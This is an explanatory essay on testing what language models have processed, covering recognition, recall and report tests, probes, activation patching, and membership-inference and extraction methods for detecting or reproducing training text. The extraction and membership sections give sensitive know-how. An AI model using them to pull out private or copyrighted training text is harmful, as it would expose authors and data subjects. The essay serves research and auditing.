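# What recognition, recall and report tests show about what a language model processed

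## Three meanings of "processed" and three kinds of test

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, and it answers questions by predicting the answer. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, and its users then give it more text in a prompt. Researchers often want to know whether a particular text had an effect, for example whether a certain novel was in the training data or whether a hint in a question influenced the answer. They can test the model much as a psychologist would test a person, by asking it to pick the text out from others it was never given (recognition), reproduce the text (recall), or answer a question about what it noticed (report). These tests often give conflicting results, partly because people use "processed" to mean several different things.

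A language model might have a forty-page supply contract in its prompt. Clause 14 lets the buyer cancel on nineteen days' notice, a period too unusual to guess. The user asks whether the buyer can cancel before the end of June, and the model answers yes.

Saying that the model processed clause 14 could mean three things. The clause could be *encoded*, meaning that some measurement of the model's internal activity would recover the nineteen days. It could be *used*, meaning that changing nineteen to ninety would change the answer about June. Or it could be *reportable*, meaning that the model states the notice period when asked.

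A model can easily process a clause in one of these senses but not another. Its internal activity might encode the nineteen days while its answer relies on what supply contracts usually say, so the clause is encoded but not used. Clause 14 might change the answer, but the model might cite clause 9 when asked for its reasons. Or the model might quote clause 14 perfectly on request after failing to use it in its advice. A claim that the model used the clause should therefore specify what the model used it for. Quoting the notice period is one use of the clause, and working out what happens in June is another.

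With training text, we also need to distinguish the content of a passage from the fact that the model was trained on it. A model can recite the opening of a famous novel without being able to identify whether it learned the words from the novel itself or from the many web pages that quote it.

### Weights, prompts and the residual stream

Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that hold whatever the model keeps of a training text. A prompt's tokens pass through the model when the question is asked, but they don't change the weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use.

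Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, at each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. One part of each layer, *attention*, moves information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model turns the final vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

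So when the model answers the question about June, its attention can still draw on the tokens of clause 14. A person in a memory experiment can't look back at the list, because the experimenter has taken it away. The text is also absent when a model is tested on its training text, so a failure on that kind of test needs a different explanation from a failure on a prompt.

Researchers can also bypass text by adding a vector directly to the residual stream. They then ask the model whether it notices anything, and compare its answers with those from sham trials, in which they ask the same question without adding a vector.

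### Recognition, recall and report

In a recognition test, the model must tell an item it was given from a *foil*, an item it was not given. Psychologists call these items "old" and "new", and Psych Web's *Recognition Testing*, a teaching page, points out that this departs from everyday usage. A person may have known the word "river" since childhood, but it counts as "old" only if it was on the list they studied.

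With a language model there are two ways to run such a test, and they bear on different meanings of "processed". The obvious one is to ask the model whether it has seen the item. The other needs no statement from the model at all. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained models on a set of study sentences and then compared the model's *loss* on each study sentence with its loss on a foil. Loss is low when the model gives a text high probability. Orhan scored a trial as correct when

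loss(study sentence) < loss(foil).

Passing this version of the test shows that training on the sentence changed the model's predictions, but not whether the model could report having seen it.

In a recall test the model must produce the item itself. Orhan gave the model the first half of each study sentence as a cue, let it complete the rest, and measured the longest match between the true sentence and the cue plus the completion. Since the cue is half the sentence, a score of about 0.5 means the model recalled nothing, and 1 means perfect recall. This test is stricter than comparing losses, because a weak trace may lower the loss on a sentence just below the loss on a foil, but to reproduce the sentence the model must rank the right token first at every step.

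In a report test, the researcher asks the model what it noticed, relied on or is representing, for example, "Which clause decided your answer?" Report tests are harder to score than recognition and recall tests because the researcher knows which sentences were in the study set but doesn't know in advance which clause decided the answer. Checking the report therefore requires separate evidence of what the model used.

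| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, by comparing losses | Exposure changed the model's predictions, provided the foils are fair | The trace may be weak, or the foil may have been more probable from the start |
| Recognition, by asking | The model can state that it met the item, provided it does not say so about everything | The content may be encoded without any record of the encounter |
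| Recall | The content is encoded and the cue was enough to bring it out, provided nobody could guess it | Another cue might work, or the model may have learned not to reproduce such text |
| Report | The model can state what it noticed or relied on, provided its answer changes when the facts do | The information may still be encoded and used |

The provisos are important. The example uses nineteen days' notice because many contracts give thirty. If clause 14 gave thirty, a model that had never read the contract might well produce the right number.

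### Hits, false alarms and foils

Suppose a model answers "seen" to 90% of the old items. That says little until one knows how often it answers "seen" to the new ones. Psychologists call a "seen" to an old item a hit and a "seen" to a new item a false alarm, and they combine the two rates in a measure named d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula assumes that each item has some degree of familiarity, and that the model answers "seen" whenever familiarity exceeds a cut-off. The familiarity of old items forms one bell curve, and that of new items forms another of the same width. D-prime is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but not d-prime.

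Suppose the model with 90% hits also answers "seen" to 60% of new items. Its z(0.90) is 1.28 and its z(0.60) is 0.25, so its d-prime is about 1.03. A more cautious model that answers "seen" to 70% of old items and 31% of new ones has a d-prime of 0.52 + 0.50, or about 1.02. With equal numbers of old and new items, the cautious model is correct more often (about 70% against 65%), although the two models separate old from new almost equally well.

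A model that always answers "seen" has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Because z(1) is infinite, analysts lower both rates slightly before converting them to z-scores. If they lower both by the same amount, the difference between the z-scores is 0, so the perfect hit rate is no evidence that the model can tell seen items from unseen ones.

Forced choice is another way to deal with a habit of saying yes. The experimenter shows an old item and a foil side by side, and the subject has to pick one, so saying yes to everything is not an option. According to Psych Web, people who believe they are guessing on such a test usually do better than chance.

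A test often yields a graded score, such as a loss or a stated confidence. Researchers then report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen null case. If three old items have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three new ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the old item scores higher in eight of the nine old-new pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. For the two bell curves above, a d-prime of 1.03 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

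None of these numbers corrects for bad foils. If the old items are blog posts from 2022 and the foils are news stories from 2025, a high AUROC may show only that the two sets differ in style or date. Old items and foils have to match in everything except exposure. Orhan's simplest experiment matched them by random selection. He collected 6,007 sentences from four blogs, all recent enough to be missing from the models' original training data, drew 600 at random for study and another 600 as foils, and repeated the experiment four times with fresh draws.

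The choice of foils also determines how detailed a memory the test can detect. A model that retained only the gist of a sentence could still distinguish it from an unrelated one, so Orhan also used paraphrases as foils, and then sentences that differed from the original by one synonym ("duty" for "obligation"). To distinguish the original from that last kind of foil, a model needs to retain something close to the exact wording. However, another language model wrote the close foils, and a machine's paraphrase may be more or less probable than a blogger's sentence for reasons unrelated to exposure. Running the same pairs through the model before training would give a baseline.

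People also make more false alarms when foils are close to the studied items. Psych Web reports the memory researcher Benton Underwood's finding that people who had read "bottom" on a list later claimed to recognise "top" about 32% of the time. Comparing d-primes across studies therefore requires checking the foils used in each.

### Linear probes and activation patching

Recognition, recall and report tests all use the model's output. To find out whether something is encoded, researchers have to examine the model's internal activations, usually with a *linear probe*. Suppose a researcher has a thousand contracts, half with a notice period under a month and half with a longer one. The researcher runs each contract through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, and fits a simple classifier to the recorded vectors. The classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a coefficient,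 adds up the results, and predicts "short" if the total is above a threshold. The researcher then tests it on contracts that weren't used to fit it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that Bürger and colleagues fitted to layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. With some preliminary processing of the vectors, the probe distinguished true statements from false ones in a test set with 94% accuracy.

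A high score suggests that the information is there, but it needs checking, because the vectors are so long that a classifier can find a pattern in almost anything. A low score is ambiguous, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, since the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which linear probes did well on random control tasks. In one such task, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and measure how well a probe learns those labels. If the probe learns them about as well as the real property, it may only have memorised the words.

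Even a clean high score does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The researcher chose what the probe should look for, and the model's later layers may never use that pattern, which may be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with specially built datasets and found that a probe could reliably recover a linguistic property even when the model could not use that property for its task. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on the model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, but the study concludes that the probe's direction did not engage the mechanism behind the falsehoods the model went on to write. That result comes from one fairly small model, though the same reasoning applies to other models.

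To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change something and measure the effect. In one method, they use the probe to find the direction in the vectors that carries the property, delete that direction, and measure how much the model's performance changes. In another, *activation patching*, they overwrite some of the model's internal activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

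*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the internal activity. In the second, it continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the vector at one layer and one token position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the output stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else, or the model had another copy of it. In practice, researchers repeat the swap at many layers and positions. For the contract, they would save the activity from a version with ninety days' notice, patch it into the run with nineteen days' notice, and check whether the answer about June changes.

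Patching is better evidence of use than a probe, but its results depend on how it is done. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, on models of up to six billion parameters, that both the way a prompt is corrupted and the way the change in output is measured could alter the conclusion. Some corruptions also seemed to push models into states they would not normally enter. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) offer a sensible response in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They split what people infer from a probe's accuracy into four claims, ranging from decodability to causal use, and propose that researchers give a separate verdict on each.

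### When two tests disagree

Psychologists call it a *dissociation* when one measure shows an effect and another, on the same material, shows none. Decades of experience in human psychology mostly give reason to be cautious about inferring from a dissociation that two different systems are at work, or that the subject has knowledge it cannot access.

People ordinarily recognise more than they can recall. In 1973 Endel Tulving and his colleague Thomson found the reverse in an experiment that *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes. Participants studied pairs such as *whisky*–WATER and were told to learn the word in capitals. They then saw a new cue, *lake*, and wrote down six words that it brought to mind, often including "water". When asked to circle the words they had studied, they circled only 24% of the studied words they had written. When they were then given the original cue,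 *whisky*, they recalled 63% of the studied words.

People failed to recognise a word in their own handwriting, then minutes later produced it from memory. Tulving and Thomson proposed that a cue works only if the person stored it along with the item. On this account, *whisky* had fixed the word's meaning as something to drink, while *lake* brought up something to swim in. *Encoding specificity revisited* reports later experiments that support this only in part. When the study cue and the new cue were related to the word in the same way, people recognised 46% or 53% of the words, depending on the relation. Recognition fell to 32% with one kind of mismatch, as predicted, but was still 46% with the opposite mismatch.

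The comparison also gave people a helpful cue in the recall test but not in the recognition test, a problem that *When is recall higher than recognition?* points out in a similar experiment. If both tests included the cue, recognition should do at least as well as recall. The 24% is also a hit rate, so reluctance to circle words would lower it. These problems don't undermine Tulving and Pearlstone's distinction between information that is *available* in memory and information that is *accessible* at the time of the test. A language model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another, so the failure alone doesn't show whether the information is missing or the prompt was a bad cue.

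A single dissociation may also mean only that one test is harder than the other. Suppose each item leaves a trace with a strength between 0 and 1, recognition needs a strength of 0.3, and recall needs 0.7. Every item at 0.5 will pass the recognition test and fail the recall test. This looks like a dissociation even though both tests depend on the same trace, measured on the same scale.

The classic remedy is a *double dissociation*: one condition spoils test A and spares test B, and another condition does the reverse. Differences in difficulty alone cannot easily produce that pattern. It still does not prove that there are two separate systems. A keyboard with a dead E ruins a letter and leaves a column of figures alone, a keyboard with a dead 7 does the opposite, and nobody would conclude that keyboards have one part for prose and another for arithmetic. Kadlec and van Rooij favour a stronger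 pattern, the *reversed association*, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. They credit Dunn and Kirsner with showing that it is enough to infer at least two processes. (The process-dissociation method, which sets two influences against each other within one task, is a different tool despite the name.)

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) is the most useful guide for report tests. It reviews the evidence that people learn without awareness and concludes that such learning had not been satisfactorily established in any area it covers. Its objections are based on two requirements. The *Information Criterion* requires the report test to elicit the information that actually drives performance. The *Sensitivity Criterion* requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious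 knowledge, which in practice means it must be at least as sensitive as the performance test.

Their main illustration is an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues. Participants pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen held a target. In each set of seven trials, rules determined the target's place on the seventh from its places on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. Participants got faster across 4,608 seventh trials and slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules, so they had learnt something. Yet no participant could state a rule or even say which four trials mattered.

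It fails both criteria, although it appears to be a clean case of knowledge without awareness. Participants had to give a complete sequence to count as aware, but they could get faster without knowing one. Trial 6 alone helped predict where the target would appear on trial 7. After a target in quarter A, the seventh was twice as likely to appear in A or D as in B or C. Someone who noticed and reported only this pattern would have been scored as unaware. The speed test also provided memory cues that the interview lacked, namely the screen, the keyboard and the rhythm of the task.

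Both faults also apply to tests of language models. A researcher might ask the model which clause decided its answer about June and accept only "clause 14", when the model had used a summary on page 2 that repeats the nineteen days. If the model answered "the summary on page 2", the researcher would mark a true report wrong.

Shanks and St. John advise making the two tests as alike as possible and varying only the instructions. Asking people about their awareness during the task, instead of afterwards, can change the awareness being measured. In one study they cite, people who had to judge their awareness while learning later seemed aware of 77% of the relationships, compared with 18% for people who did not.

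Researchers can get closer to a matched comparison with a language model than psychologists can with people. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) runs a model once on a question, such as whether one event causes another, and compares a linear probe's reading of the internal activity with the model's yes-or-no answer. Both come from the same item, prompt and internal state. The study reports that models can encode the direction of cause while their answers fail to express it. The Sensitivity Criterion still applies, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the yes-or-no answer did not, so part of the gap could arise because the probe is a better instrument. The study therefore also removes the relevant directions from the internal activity, and swaps values along them, to see what they do inside the model.

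## Training text: recognised, recalled, or stored and not produced

A researcher who tests a finished model on its training text usually doesn't know how often, if ever, that text appeared in training. Orhan avoided this problem by doing the last stretch of training himself. He took 19 existing models, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion weights, and trained each on 600 study sentences for one, two or three passes. Then he ran his two tests, comparing losses and having the models complete half-sentences.

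### Orhan's sentences and word lists

After a single exposure, almost all the models distinguished the study sentences from the foils with very high accuracy. Foils that were paraphrases or one-word substitutions made the test slightly harder. After two or three exposures, every model was near perfect with every type of foil. Orhan copied the design from Roger Shepard's 1967 experiment with people, and all the models scored higher than the people did. Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler, so the comparison probably favoured the people.

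Orhan also tried meaningless material, including lists of 25 words drawn at random from the vocabulary of *Moby Dick*. A language model normally gives an ordinary sentence a much higher probability, and so a lower loss, than a list like that. After one exposure to the lists, the models had a lower loss on them than on ordinary sentences they had never seen.

Part of that reversal came from the foils. In the model whose losses Orhan plotted, training on word lists lowered the loss on lists but raised it on ordinary sentences, as if training had increased the probability the model assigned to lists in general. Comparing studied lists with new lists avoids this problem, and the models passed that version of the test too.

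Recall took longer, and no model came close to perfect recall after one exposure. After two, the best models completed ordinary sentences very well but were still near chance on word lists and scrambled letters. After three, most models completed the ordinary sentences almost perfectly, and the best did well on the word lists and scrambled letters too. Orhan also found that the sentences one model recalled perfectly after a single exposure were shorter than the others, but the model had not assigned them higher probability before training, so it was not just guessing predictable sentences.

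He then tested how long the memories lasted by training GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on the study sentences three times and then on sentences from news articles. Recall dropped steeply over the first ten or so updates (single adjustments of the weights) and more slowly after that. It was still above chance after 100,000 updates, and the model still completed some sentences almost perfectly. Recall of the word lists was at chance after about ten updates, but the model could distinguish studied lists from new ones long after it could no longer complete them.

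A single trace that weakens over time would explain this if recognition works with a weaker trace than recall does. The lists were still encoded in the weights and still affected the model's predictions after the recall test could no longer detect them.

These results show what a model can retain under favourable conditions. Orhan ran about 20,000 training runs to find the settings that gave the best memory, including the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers don't choose their settings to preserve individual sentences. To check whether his fully trained models were unusual, Orhan repeated the experiments on a GPT-J that he had trained from scratch on 0.04% of the normal amount of text. It behaved much the same, which suggests that the results don't depend much on the stage of training, but they may still depend on the settings.

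### Membership inference

Most people who want to know what a model was trained on can't retrain it. An author may suspect that a company used her novel, or a researcher may worry that questions used to test models leaked into the training data. *Membership inference* is the attempt to tell from the finished model whether a particular text was in its training data. Its methods are called "attacks" because the field grew out of computer security. Texts from the training data are called "members", and the foils are called "non-members".

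The simplest attack computes the model's loss on a text and labels it as training data if the loss is low. This works badly because some texts are easy to predict even if the model never saw them. Repetitive legal boilerplate, for example, can have a low loss. Later attacks try to correct for this. Zlib, for instance, compares the loss with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text, which offsets the effect of repetition.

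ReCaLL was one of the most successful attacks when it appeared. Despite its name, which stands for "relative conditional log-likelihood", it is a recognition test, because the model never has to produce the text. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RECALL*, put a prefix P, made of texts known not to be in the training data, in front of the text x. They then measured how much the prefix changed the text's log-likelihood (LL), the logarithm of the probability the model gives it:

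ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x).

Log-likelihoods are negative, and more probable texts have values closer to zero. Suppose a memorised text scores −2.0 per token on its own and −2.4 after the prefix. Its ReCaLL score is 1.2. An unfamiliar text might go from −3.0 to −3.1, for a score of 1.03. The idea is that an unfamiliar prefix lowers the model's confidence more in a memorised text, because that confidence was higher to begin with.

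On the WikiMIA benchmark, ReCaLL reached an average AUROC of about 0.90, compared with about 0.75 for the next best method. However, WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. An article that mentions an event in 2023 can therefore be identified as a non-member from its content alone.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), by Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, exposed this weakness with classifiers that don't use the language model. On WikiMIA, a classifier based only on which words occurred in each article identified 94.7% of members with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a d-prime of about 3.3 (as cited by Wang, Wang and colleagues in *CheckMIABench*, 2026). ReCaLL's 0.90 is therefore no evidence of memory, since the dates alone could have produced it. On a second benchmark with better-matched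 texts, Xie and colleagues' own averages for ReCaLL were only 0.53 to 0.57.

*FiMMIA* (2025) ran similar model-free checks on several newer benchmarks for text and images and found that most had the same flaw as WikiMIA, with severe differences between members and non-members. The common precaution of discarding non-members that share many phrases with the training data can make these differences worse, because it removes stock phrases from the non-members but leaves them in the members. Wang and colleagues cite a case where a word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86 after this filtering.

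A neater way to get fair foils is to use a copy of the model saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the training texts before they start, so the texts used early are no different in kind from those used later. Texts used before the copy was saved are members, and texts used afterwards are foils. Wang and colleagues did this with copies of Pythia, a family of openly documented models, saved at update 97,000. They tried six attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion weights, and none scored significantly above chance.

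In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members on wording in every domain, and on date and quality where they had the information. They ran 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best attacks reached an average AUROC of 0.68. Among the attacks that needed no labelled examples, Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, did best.

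| Test | AUROC of a classifier that never consults the model | AUROC of ReCaLL | Best AUROC of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, older against newer articles (Xie and colleagues) | Not given as an AUROC, but 94.7% hits at 5% false alarms | About 0.90 | About 0.90 (ReCaLL) |
| Pythia, texts before and after a saved copy (Wang and colleagues) | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.51, not significant |
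| OLMo 2, matched texts (Shi and colleagues) | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The scores behind the 0.68 average vary widely with the material. The more effective attacks averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.59 on everything outside the curated maths sets. Repetition does not seem to explain the difference, because the web pages had appeared in training nine times on average and were still harder to detect than maths solutions that had appeared 1.5 times. The timing does not seem to explain it either. OLMo 2 was trained on the maths late, but it was trained on Stack Exchange forum posts at the same stage, and the attacks scored about 0.61 on those.

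ReCaLL's ranking was also reversed on GSM8K, where its AUROC of 0.10 means that it usually scored members below non-members. The problems share such a rigid format that a prefix of other maths problems served as a worked example and made the members easier to predict. Reversing the scores would give an excellent detector, with an AUROC of 0.90, but an author with one novel and no labelled examples has no way to know that the scores need reversing.

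Shi and colleagues also compared well-matched and poorly matched versions of the test to measure the effect of poor matching. It changed the scores of individual attacks by as much as 0.42, sometimes lowering them. On a set of mathematical web pages, it raised the score of the simple loss attack by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. A poorly matched benchmark can therefore hide a real signal as well as produce a false one.

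Orhan's models recognised text nearly perfectly after one exposure, but Wang and colleagues found no recognition in Pythia. Forgetting explains part of the difference. The Pythia experiment sampled members evenly from the first 97,000 updates, so the average member was about 48,000 updates old. But in Orhan's experiment, recognition after three exposures lasted longer than that. The more likely explanation is that his training settings, tuned for memory, left a much stronger trace than ordinary training does. The Pythia experiment could also have missed a weak trace, because its standard errors were around 0.013 and a true AUROC of 0.52 could easily look like chance.

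There is some evidence that a stronger test detects more training text. In LiRA, an attack which needs a lot of computing, researchers train many extra models, some with the text being tested and some without, and compare the target model's loss on that text with the losses of both groups. They can then see how low the loss would be without exposure, which attacks that use less computing can only estimate. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used LiRA on models of up to a billion weights. It detected training texts, but the AUROC stayed under 0.7 in practical settings.

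Shi and colleagues tested two attacks that work by prompting. In one, the researcher names the dataset and tells the model to complete an item from it. In the other, the model has to pick the original wording from among altered versions. Both averaged 0.49, no better than guessing. The answers to these prompts therefore showed no trace of the training text, although the same models' losses showed at least a modest one.

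Even a perfect attack would leave a difficulty over what counts as membership. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target", because web text is full of near-copies. A newspaper article might be missing from the training data while twenty websites that quote most of it are there. An attack that says "member" is wrong about the article and right about nearly all of its sentences. A court might care a great deal about the difference, but the model's weights may hardly reflect it. (Influence functions, which estimate how much each training text contributed to an output, face the same near-copies.)

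### Extraction and repeated sampling

*Extraction* means getting a model to reproduce its training text. It is much better evidence than a low loss, because a model is very unlikely to produce a page of a novel by chance. The usual test gives the model the start of a passage and lets it continue by *greedy decoding*, taking the most probable token at each step. Orhan used this method for his recall test and thought it was probably too strict.

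The trouble is that one wrong token ruins the attempt. Suppose the right continuation is 40 tokens long. The model gives 39 of those tokens a probability of 0.926 each, but at one point it gives the right token only 0.02, because another word has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the other word every time, so a researcher who uses it will conclude that the model doesn't remember the passage. Yet the probability of the whole correct continuation is

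0.926³⁹ × 0.02 ≈ 0.001.

If the researcher instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the passage will come out about once in a thousand attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and in 3,000 attempts it is about 0.95. With access to the model's token probabilities, the researcher needn't sample at all and can multiply them directly.

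Even one success in a thousand attempts can't be luck for a passage of this length. A model that had never seen the text and gave each correct token a probability of 0.1, a high estimate for most prose, would produce all 40 tokens with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Passages that are easy to predict, such as a standard copyright notice, need a comparison with similar text from outside the training data.

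Repeated sampling on its own is much weaker evidence that a model has stored a fact than that it has stored a long passage. If a model is asked who a minor politician married and gives the right name once in a thousand attempts, it may just be guessing common names.

A failure to extract a passage is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the passage never appears in 1,000 attempts with one prompt, its probability for that prompt is very likely below 0.003, but it could be much higher with a longer or different opening.

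### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much factual knowledge a model holds without expressing it. They asked three models of seven to nine billion weights about 1,700 questions each, on who someone married, who made a product, who wrote a book, or which record label an artist belonged to. For every question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer to the list if the model had not produced it.

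They then scored the candidate answers and, much as with the AUROC, counted how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. They did this once with scores from the model's outputs and once with scores from a linear probe. The probe was trained on separate questions to predict whether a candidate answer was correct, using the model's internal activity when given the question and that answer.

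One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma, one of the three models, assigned "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones made eight pairs, and these probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the model whether each answer was true and used its confidence as the score. That score ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

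Across the study, the probe scored 40% higher on average than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model to judge an answer worked better than the other output-based scores in every comparison. This matches the human pattern of recognising more than one can recall.

For 56% of the questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model had never answered correctly. Under a stricter definition, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 0.01, the 9% fell to 7.2%.

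This is stronger evidence that the model had stored those answers than most probing studies provide. A probe that only recognises wrong answers could do well by detecting the model's uncertainty, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't mean knowing the right one. It is harder to rank one answer above all its rivals by detecting uncertainty.

Still, the added answer came from a database, while the other answers all came from the model, and a probe might respond to that difference. A good control would be to add a *wrong* answer that the model had never produced and see how often the probe ranked it first. The probe's training makes the problem less likely, though. Its correct examples were answers that the model had given as its first choice, so any bias it learned should have favoured the kind of answer the model tends to give.

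The probe also read the model's internal activity when "Volvo Buses" was already in the input, whereas the model had to answer without seeing it. So the result is about recognition. It shows that the model encodes something linking the right answer to the question, but not that the answer was present internally while the model was failing to produce it.

### Facts that models can complete but not answer

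Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google and the Technion (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Their paper, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, concluded that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but that without reasoning first the models could not recall 26–34% of the facts.

Nobody outside the companies can inspect the weights of such models, so Calderon and colleagues defined encoding by the models' behaviour. One fact they tested was that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. In the first encoding test, the model had to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which was cut off just before Paterson's name. In the second, the passage ended with a question about the bassist. The model gave eight responses to each prompt, and the fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses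 to either prompt were correct.

The fact counted as known only if, without the passage, the model got more than half of its responses right on each of four questions. Two questions asked for the bassist in different words, and the other two gave the bassist and asked for the band.

By this report's definitions, the "encoding" test is a recall test with a very strong cue. Passing it shows that the model has encoded the fact, provided the passage doesn't give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that were hard to guess from the passage, and the smallest model they tested, with a billion weights, failed to encode 85% of the facts. So the passages didn't simply contain the answers, although a stronger model may be better at guessing from the same clues. Running the test on events that happened after training ended would show how much guessing contributes.

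The scoring rule matters more, because it can produce a gap between encoding and recall in a model that has none. Suppose a model passes any prompt about any fact with a probability of 0.9, independently, so the Wikipedia passage doesn't help. It would pass at least one of two prompts 99% of the time, but all four of the others only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The result would be 99% of facts encoded and a third not recalled, which is almost exactly the headline finding.

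Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the rule can't explain the gap so neatly. If the answers were always all right or all wrong, it would explain none of the gap. The rule still makes "nearly a third" an unreliable measure of how much knowledge is inaccessible. It would be fairer to compare one prompt that includes the passage with one that doesn't.

Calderon and colleagues' comparisons between kinds of fact are more convincing because the same rule applies to both kinds. They compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Obscurity hurt Gemini 3 Pro's recall far more than its encoding. The model encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the facts it encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

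This looks like what Tulving and Thomson found with *whisky* and *lake*. If an obscure fact appeared in one training article, the model may need a prompt similar to that article to recall it, while a popular fact appears in many wordings, so many different prompts can elicit it. In this study, however, small changes in wording made no significant difference, although the direction of the question made a large one.

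### The reversal curse and multiple choice

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B and asks for A. Berglund and colleagues called this the *reversal curse*. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

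Training by prediction helps explain why a model can fail to recall a fact in reverse. When the model is trained on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", the update makes "Boardwalk" more probable after "Oasis", but doesn't directly make "Oasis" more probable after "Boardwalk". People who learn the sentence can usually recall the fact in either direction, but for the model these are two different predictions.

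In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 correctly answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. When the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice, with one correct option and three plausible wrong ones, the reversed questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four. Calderon and colleagues concluded that the models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

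I don't think that follows, because the options change the task. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can start from the band and check whether Bobby Paterson belongs to it, which is the direction it learned. Multiple choice turns one reversed question into four forward ones, so a model with no backward association could pass.

A model could also pass by elimination. The reversed question in the example asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question rules out Friends Again, and a model that knows who founded Deacon Blue can rule that out too. That leaves two options, even if the model knows nothing about Love and Money.

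The test guards against some kinds of luck. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options so that each position was correct in exactly two of the eight responses, so a model that always chose the first option would fail. A model that picked at random among all four would get more than half of its responses right only about 3% of the time. But if a model can rule out two options, it will succeed 36% of the time by picking at random between the other two, and about half the time by consistently preferring one of them. Reversed questions were often *easier* in this format, so I suspect that their wrong options were easier to rule out.

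So multiple choice shows that the model has stored something relevant, which might be the fact itself, a loose association between two names, or knowledge about the wrong options. One way to separate these would be to replace the right answer with "none of these". A model working by elimination should then often choose whichever option it couldn't rule out. Another way would be to ask the same questions about invented bands and people, where any success above chance must come from how the options were written.

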